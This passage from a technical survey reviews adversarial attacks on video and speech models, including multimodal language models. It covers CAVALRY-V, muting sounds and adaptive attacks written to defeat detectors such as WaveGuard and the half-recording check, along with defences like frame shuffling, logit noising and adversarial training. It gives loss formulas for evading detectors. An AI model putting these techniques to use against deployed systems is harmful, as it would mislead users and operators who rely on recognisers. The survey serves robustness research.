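Some attacks lengthen the generated text deliberately by delaying the end token. An untargeted attack can also lengthen it as a side effect, even with no term for the end token in its objective. For example, the perturbations in *TransferBreaker* often made Whisper repeat itself.

A muting sound did not transfer even between two English-only versions of Whisper, much as the targeted perturbations failed to transfer between other recognisers. This suggests that the end token may not be a weak point common to all such models.

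The evidence therefore suggests that these are old attacks with better-chosen targets, rather than a new kind of attack. Their consequences differ from those of earlier attacks in ways that the usual measures do not capture. An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100 per cent, the same as one in which every word is wrong, but it looks like the correct transcript of a silent recording. Neither the word error rate nor the fooling rate includes the time a model takes to answer.

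### Wrong answers from a trained generator

Other attacks on video language models are designed only to make the answer wrong, not to produce a particular text. Their fooling rate is hard to define because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far an attack lowers a model's score on a set of questions about videos.

They train a generator that turns each frame into a perturbation of up to 16 levels out of 255. It learns to maximise

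λ₁ · L_sem + λ₂ · L_vis + λ₃ · L_aux.

L_sem is the loss for the correct answer, summed over its tokens, as in any untargeted attack. L_vis measures how far the perturbation moves the features in the model's image encoder, and L_aux does the same for a separate image classifier trained on attacked images. This training makes the classifier's features change more smoothly and may help the perturbations transfer.

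The generator was trained first on a collection of 400 million captioned images, then on questions about images, and finally on questions about videos. In the last stage, each batch contained frames from one video, to encourage similar perturbations in neighbouring frames. The first stage alone took 1.4 million steps, but the trained generator can process a video of several minutes within seconds.

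Zhang and colleagues computed all the gradients on a small version of InternVL 2.5, then tested seven other models on MMBench-Video, whose clips last between 30 seconds and 6 minutes. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

| Model | Score without attack | Best earlier attack | CAVALRY-V | Drop with CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5, 8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 8% |
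| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 6% |
| LLaVA-Video, 7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 10% |

The attack lowered scores by a total of 1.13 points over the seven models, compared with 0.92 points for the best earlier attack on each model. The paper's headline figure of 22.8 per cent is the increase from 0.92 to 1.13. The scores themselves fell by about 10 per cent on average, so the models still answered most questions about as well as before.

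It is unclear how much of this drop required a trained generator, because the comparison did not include random noise of the same strength. A perturbation of 16 levels in every frame is strong, so noise might also have lowered the scores. The advantage over earlier attacks was only 0.01 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.02 for three other models, and the paper gives no margin of error for the grading.

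Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack breaks the link between the picture and the answer. In their illustrated example, the model called a Mercedes-Benz a Fiat but correctly explained non-Newtonian fluids, which it could do without the video. The scores partly support this, since for most models they fell more on questions about what is visible than on questions that require reasoning. For GPT-4.1 Mini, however, the drops were about equal (0.20 and 0.22 points).

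### Which video language models resist best?

A broader comparison gives no simple ranking of models by size or developer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, tested 23 models on 30 tasks. In two tasks, they perturbed selected frames with an attack designed to transfer between models, and asked the models to classify or describe the video.

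The four models that ranked highest in these two tasks were all small open ones, led by MiniCPM-V 2.6. The five commercial models came 6th, 12th, 13th, 17th and 18th. Claude Sonnet 4, first in the benchmark overall, came 12th, and GPT-4o came 18th. In two model families, the larger version ranked higher. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Video came 5th and the 7-billion version 22nd, while those of Qwen2.5-VL came 14th and 19th.

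Ranks do not measure the size of the differences. They may also depend on the models used to compute the perturbations, because a target that resembles those models is easier to fool. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the 23 models are susceptible.

CAVALRY-V was also tested on three of the models, and the results only partly match the benchmark rankings. MiniCPM-o 2.6 came 3rd in the benchmark and lost 8 per cent of its score to CAVALRY-V, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B came 19th and lost 14 per cent. But LLaVA-Video 7B came 22nd and lost only 8 per cent, so a model that resists one attack comparatively well may do badly against another.

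## Detecting and resisting the attacks

A defender of a video or speech model can check each frame against its neighbours, which a defender of an image model cannot do. The argument that time betrays an attack goes as follows:

1. Neighbouring frames in a natural recording agree with each other, so a model's answer should survive if someone disturbs their order or removes a part.
2. An attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact sequence, and it stops working when that sequence changes.
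3. A defender who disturbs the sequence, or compares its parts, can therefore neutralise the perturbation or detect it.

The second premise describes attackers who don't expect the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and a defence that stops only older attacks may fail against it.

### Shuffling the frames

In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested both premises on 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that all four of their models labelled correctly. The models were I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D, a compact convolutional model that reads 16 frames.

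They first replaced every frame of a clip with copies of a single frame, so that nothing moved. The models still labelled 62.3 to 69.4 per cent of the clips correctly. Shuffling the frames did less harm. The first premise therefore holds for these models, but mainly because they recognise many actions from objects and backgrounds and make little use of motion. Shuffling never changed the label of a clip of horse riding, but it often changed the label of a clip of somebody eating chips, where only the movement reveals the action. A model that had to distinguish opening a door from closing it would probably lose much more accuracy.

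The researchers then applied the iterated gradient sign attack to all frames, with a limit of 4 levels out of 255. Accuracy fell to between 0.3 and 8.3 per cent. Random reordering brought it back above 50 per cent for every model except X3D.

The finished defence fills the clip with short runs of frames copied from nearby positions. For example, frames 14 to 16 may replace frames 10 to 12. The software does this ten times and combines the answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

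| Model | Attacked, no defence | Clean, shuffled | Attacked, shuffled | Adaptive attack, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| SlowFast | 2.3 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 94.8 |
| ir-CSN | 8.3 | 88.1 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| X3D | 1.8 | 90.8 | 37.6 | 52.2 |

Accuracy on clean clips was 100 per cent by construction before shuffling, which lowered it by between 2.3 and 11.9 percentage points. The accuracy figures for attacked clips may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each model's settings using the same clips. X3D benefited least because a perturbation computed for one of its frames also works in nearby frames, so moving it a short way does little to weaken the attack.

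For the adaptive attack, Hwang and colleagues averaged the loss over many random orders, using expectation over transformations. This attack did less damage than the ordinary one on all four models. They suggest that there are too many possible orders to average over. But an attacker who knows about the shuffling can still use the ordinary perturbation, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. The result is therefore weak evidence that shuffling resists an informed attacker.

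### Perturbations that work in any order

An attacker doesn't need to average over frame orders if the perturbation is the same in every frame. Suppose a clip has four frames with one number each, and the model computes a score by multiplying them by 3, −1, 2 and −1 and adding the results. If an attacker can change each number by up to ε, the pattern +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε raises the score the most, by 7ε, but its average effect over all orders of the frames is zero. Adding +ε to every frame raises the score by only 3ε, but it does so in every order.

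In the same paper, Hwang and colleagues report testing such static perturbations, but only on unshuffled clips. With the same limit of 4 levels, the perturbations fooled the models on 72.5 to 91.7 per cent of clips, compared with 91.7 to 99.7 per cent for the ordinary attack. Shuffling changes the order of a clip's pictures but leaves a static perturbation unchanged, because it is the same in every picture. Shuffling might still weaken the attack somewhat, since the attacker computed the perturbation for the original order.

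The second premise is therefore true of the usual attacks but not of all attacks. The exceptions include the repeated picture that Li and colleagues used against live video and the outline that FeatureFool adds to every frame. Li and colleagues' cyclic pattern is less resistant to reordering, because it covers only the 16 rotations of a 16-frame clip, out of about 21 trillion possible frame orders.

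In another control, the researchers computed a perturbation for each frame separately and then combined the perturbations. Accuracy was between 1.0 and 11.8 per cent, almost as low as under the ordinary attack. The perturbations in different frames hardly need to be coordinated, but each has to stay in the position for which the attacker computed it.

### Checking a frame against its neighbours

AdvIT, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the frames in order and looks for perturbed ones by predicting a frame from its neighbours and comparing the prediction with the actual frame. If an attacker has perturbed only one frame, its neighbours are clean, so the prediction should differ from the perturbed frame.

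*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that AdvIT detects an attack but does not repair the clip. Jia and colleagues added a repair step, which reconstructs the perturbed frames from clean neighbouring frames and then removes the remaining noise. They evaluated it only against black-box attacks.

*PAT* (2021) lists a figure of 97 per cent for AdvIT in its comparison of defences and reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 94.2 per cent for its own detector. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The PAT detector classifies individual frames, and the software treats a video as attacked if at least three frames look perturbed. This threshold prevents some false alarms, but a one-frame attack would get through even if the detector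 recognised that frame as altered.

Perturbing all the frames consistently should make an attack harder for AdvIT to detect. If little moves in a clip and every frame carries the same perturbation, a frame predicted from its neighbours will carry it too. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) describes an attack that alters frames with a video diffusion model and keeps their motion close to the original's. The attack ranked first or second among those compared on all five measures of temporal quality. These measures describe how smooth the video looks, so they don't show whether it would pass AdvIT.

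Some attackers deliberately do the opposite. The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) uses the term

L = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)],

where zₜ stands for the model's features of attacked frame t. Making L larger pushes the features of neighbouring frames apart, which the paper expects to help the attack transfer to other models. It should also make the attack easier for a consistency check to find. Disagreement between frames is thus something an attacker can increase or reduce, rather than an unavoidable trace.

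### Comparing part of a transcript with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, applied a consistency check to speech. Their detector transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and compares the result with the same portion of the transcript of the whole recording.

DeepSpeech transcribed the first half of one clean recording as "then good bye said the raps", and the matching part of its transcript of the whole recording was "then good bye said the rats". After an attack, it transcribed the whole recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half alone as "he goes cancer".

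The version of DeepSpeech in this test processes audio in both directions, so the second half of the recording influences the letters it transcribes from the first. Carlini and Wagner's attack optimises the whole recording and relies on this influence, which disappears when the detector cuts the recording. A recogniser that processes audio only forwards and decodes frame by frame would transcribe the first half practically the same way with or without the rest, so the detector would find no difference whether or not there was an attack.

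The detector achieved an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech against Carlini and Wagner's attack. It wrongly flags clean recordings more often when they are short. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) reports a false alarm rate of 23 per cent for clean recordings averaging 2.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 per cent for those averaging 4.6 seconds. Many spoken commands last only about two seconds.

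Yang and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. Perturbing only the first half succeeded in 2 per cent of cases, and attacking the halves separately before joining them failed. Neither is a severe test, because both ignore the way the two halves influence each other. The third attack includes the detector's check in the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · [CTC(x + δ, t) + CTC((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ)],

where the subscript k means the first part of the recording or target text, up to the cut. The table gives the detector's AUC, based on word error rate.

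| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at 2/3 | Detector cuts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.785 |

When the attacker knows where the cut will be, the detector does little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues conclude that choosing the cut at random solves this, but the AUC for random cuts already fell from 0.889 to 0.785 when the attacker prepared for three cuts instead of one.

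*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the claim that the check resists attacks. Its attack also included several cuts in the CTC loss and fooled the detector every time with very little extra perturbation, as Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) report in *WaveGuard*.

### Disturbing the sound

WaveGuard uses the fact that slight noise can undo a targeted example. The defender transcribes a recording x and a transformed version g(x), and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set character error rate.

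Hussain and colleagues compared five transformations. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding the samples to 6 bits, and filtering out high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech:

- Mel inversion reduces the recording to 80 mel bands and discards the phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. Software then estimates a waveform that fits the bands.
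- Linear predictive coding describes each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20. Software keeps the weights, which reflect the shape of the vocal tract, and uses them to turn fresh noise into speech.

All five transformations detected targeted attacks with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on 100 Common Voice clips. Accuracy was 83 to 92 per cent for the universal perturbation by Neekhara and colleagues, which has no target phrase that would disappear when the sound changes.

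An attacker who knows the transformation can require the target text from both versions of the recording:

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + c₁ · CTC(x + δ, t) + c₂ · CTC(g(x + δ), t).

Yang and colleagues had already defeated simple transformations of this kind, with success rates of 90 to 100 per cent, but the perturbation became louder. On LibriSpeech, its mean peak rose from 1.6 per cent of the recording's peak amplitude to 8.5 per cent against reduced sampling and 28 per cent against rounding. They consider these levels tolerable to listeners, which is hard to believe at 28 per cent. A defence that an attacker gets past can therefore still help by making the attack easier to hear.

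Mel inversion and linear predictive coding were harder to defeat in the adaptive tests by Hussain and colleagues, who report that an attacker could defeat mel inversion only by adding clearly audible noise. This is probably because the perturbation has to remain in the few numbers that describe the speech, and changing those numbers changes the speech itself.

Żelasko and colleagues obtained a similar result with a neural vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from its log-mel spectrogram, which they used to clean the sound before recognition rather than to detect attacks. In front of a version of DeepSpeech 2 trained with added noise, it kept the word error rate under a targeted attack to 37.2 per cent. When the attacker also computed gradients through the vocoder, the rate rose to 97.6 per cent, so the vocoder no longer preserved the correct sentence. Forcing the target phrase was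 still hard, as the error rate measured against that phrase was 93.0 per cent.

### Disturbing the scores

Logit noising, which Park and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to DeepSpeech's logits rather than to the recording. Logits are the raw scores for each character, before the model converts them into probabilities. In attacked recordings, the highest-scoring character typically led the second by only 4 to 6 points, while the lead was often larger in clean recordings. The detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the logits, decodes them again, and repeats this four times. It flags the recording if the transcript changes too much on average. The acoustic network, the slowest part, has to run only once.

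The detector caught all the attacks fed to DeepSpeech as audio files. The researchers then played 500 examples made with Yakura and Sakuma's attack through a loudspeaker and recorded them on a phone half a metre away. Logit noising missed 1.4 per cent of these, the half-recording check 58.8 per cent and a low-pass filter 98.6 per cent. Yakura and Sakuma's perturbation avoids high frequencies, so a low-pass filter would be expected to have little effect on it.

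No adaptive attack was part of this test. Park and colleagues expect one to be difficult because it would take a lot of computation, but Carlini and Wagner's margin loss would need only one extra constant:

ℓ(y, t) = max(max over s ≠ t of y(s) − y(t) + κ, 0).

Here y stands for the raw scores. With κ = 10, the loss reaches zero only when the target character leads by at least 10 points, which is more than the typical lead in the attacked recordings. The perturbation would probably have to be louder, but how much louder is unknown.

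### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it, and teach it the correct answers to the attacked examples. For weights θ, they try to

minimise over θ the average of max J(x + δ, y; θ), with the maximum over all δ within the limit ε.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use an attack to approximate it. An attack with seven gradient steps makes each round of training take about eight times as much computation. The added computation matters most for video, where every gradient covers millions of pixels, and work such as *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) aims to speed up the training.

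Kürzinger and colleagues used their moving-window attack for adversarial training. They trained the model normally for five rounds, then added attacked copies of randomly chosen batches for another five. Under attack, its word error rate was 56.8 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent for the baseline model. They report 55 per cent in their conclusion, but the nearest figure in their results, 54.8, is a character error rate. On ordinary speech, the word error rate fell from 18.6 to 16.9 per cent.

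Training may not explain all of this improvement, because the baseline had 50 million weights and the new model had 14 million. The test also used the same type of single-step attack as the training, and a stronger attack would probably have caused more errors.

The 2026 figures for Whisper look much better at first. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several attacks on Whisper-small and on four versions of it with different kinds of adversarial training. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, in per cent. The last column shows the effect of cleaning the sound with a WaveGuard transformation instead of using adversarial training.

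| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | WaveGuard transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.7–5.9 | 6.8 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 61.1 | 8.1–9.8 | 15.5 |
| Variant designed to transfer | 78.8 | 30.3–39.1 | 55.4 |
| Muting sound | 99.5 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.6 |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4 | 67.2–71.3 | 57.0 |

Adversarial training worsened performance on clean speech by only about one percentage point and seems to have made Whisper resistant to most attacks that add noise. But the researchers computed all the attacks on the undefended model, so none was adaptive. An attacker with the defended model's weights could probably do much more damage, as in the *TransferBreaker* tests. The result for the muting sound is especially hard to interpret, because such sounds had already failed to transfer between undefended versions of Whisper.

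### Changing the voice instead of adding noise

The last row of the table comes from an attack that adds no noise to the waveform. An encoder E turns the recording into a series of feature vectors, which describe the speech sounds and the voice. The attacker changes these vectors, and a vocoder V turns them back into sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖.

The attack uses a loss that rewards errors by Whisper-small and penalises both sudden jumps between neighbouring feature vectors and high-frequency noise. The penalty on jumps is meant to preserve the agreement between neighbours that consistency checks rely on. The attack takes 50 gradient steps, or about 10 seconds, per recording.

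Adversarial training hardly reduced the error rate. This was a fair test of whether training against small waveform changes protects a model against other changes, and it did not protect these four versions. Liao and colleagues did not train any model on examples from the feature-vocoder attack, so adversarial training might still help against it.

The vocoder alone doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that rewards errors, the rebuilt speech had a word error rate of 6.6 per cent. The attack also transferred to models with a different design, with error rates of 39.8 per cent for HuBERT and 42.1 per cent for wav2vec 2.0. But it was not clearly better than older attacks in every test, and after the WaveGuard transformation it beat the strongest noise attack by less than 2 percentage points on English speech. That comparison measures transcription errors,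 so it doesn't show whether WaveGuard's detector would have flagged the recordings.

Ten volunteers listened to pairs of clean and altered recordings and could not tell the two apart in 86 per cent of cases. Without the original for comparison, they noticed no significant distortion in 92 per cent of the altered recordings. Their transcripts had a word error rate of only 5.47 per cent.

In a small test with speech from three people, the researchers played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The error rate was 78.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for clean speech played in the same way. The researchers did not try a targeted version.

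### Randomised smoothing and guarantees

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input, usually many times, and takes the most common answer. Unlike shuffling or the detectors, it comes with a mathematical guarantee for classifiers, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the noise, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

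R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

This guarantee applies to video labels, but it covers only small changes to each pixel. If the noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels out of 255 and the model gives the same label to 99 per cent of noisy copies, R is about 149 levels. Spread evenly over the 4.8 million numbers in a 32-frame clip, that is a change of 0.07 levels per number. If the attacker changes only one frame, it is about 0.4 levels per number, while the weakest one-frame attacks in the earlier tests used 2.

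Smoothing can stop larger perturbations in practice, but without a guarantee. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, it raised accuracy under the iterated attack to between 44.4 and 63.0 per cent. It also reduced accuracy on clean clips to between 75.8 and 80.9 per cent, a larger drop than shuffling caused for each of the four models.

Adding noise at recognition time as a defence reduces a speech recogniser's accuracy less if the model was also trained with noise. In tests by Żelasko and colleagues, the added noise raised the transformer's word error rate on clean speech from 4.4 to 11.9 per cent, but only to 5.6 per cent if training had included noise. Under attack, the defence kept DeepSpeech 2's output far from the attacker's target phrase, with error rates against the target of 80 to 87 per cent. The transformer's output stayed much closer to the target, at 12.6 to 26.4 per cent. Both models'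 transcripts still got almost every word of the original speech wrong.

A guarantee for a whole transcript is harder to obtain than one for a label, because every word has to stay the same. Suppose each word in a ten-word sentence independently has a 0.95 probability of being transcribed correctly under noise. The whole sentence is then correct in about 60 per cent of noisy copies. If p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, the guaranteed radius is 1.64σ for a single word but only 0.25σ for the sentence. A twenty-word sentence is correct in only 36 per cent of copies, so this calculation gives no guarantee.

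The POPQORN limits do not depend on noise, but they apply to class scores rather than transcripts. Neither method gives a useful guarantee for a long transcript. A limit on the waveform also would not cover the feature-vocoder attack, which can change the waveform by far more than the limit allows.
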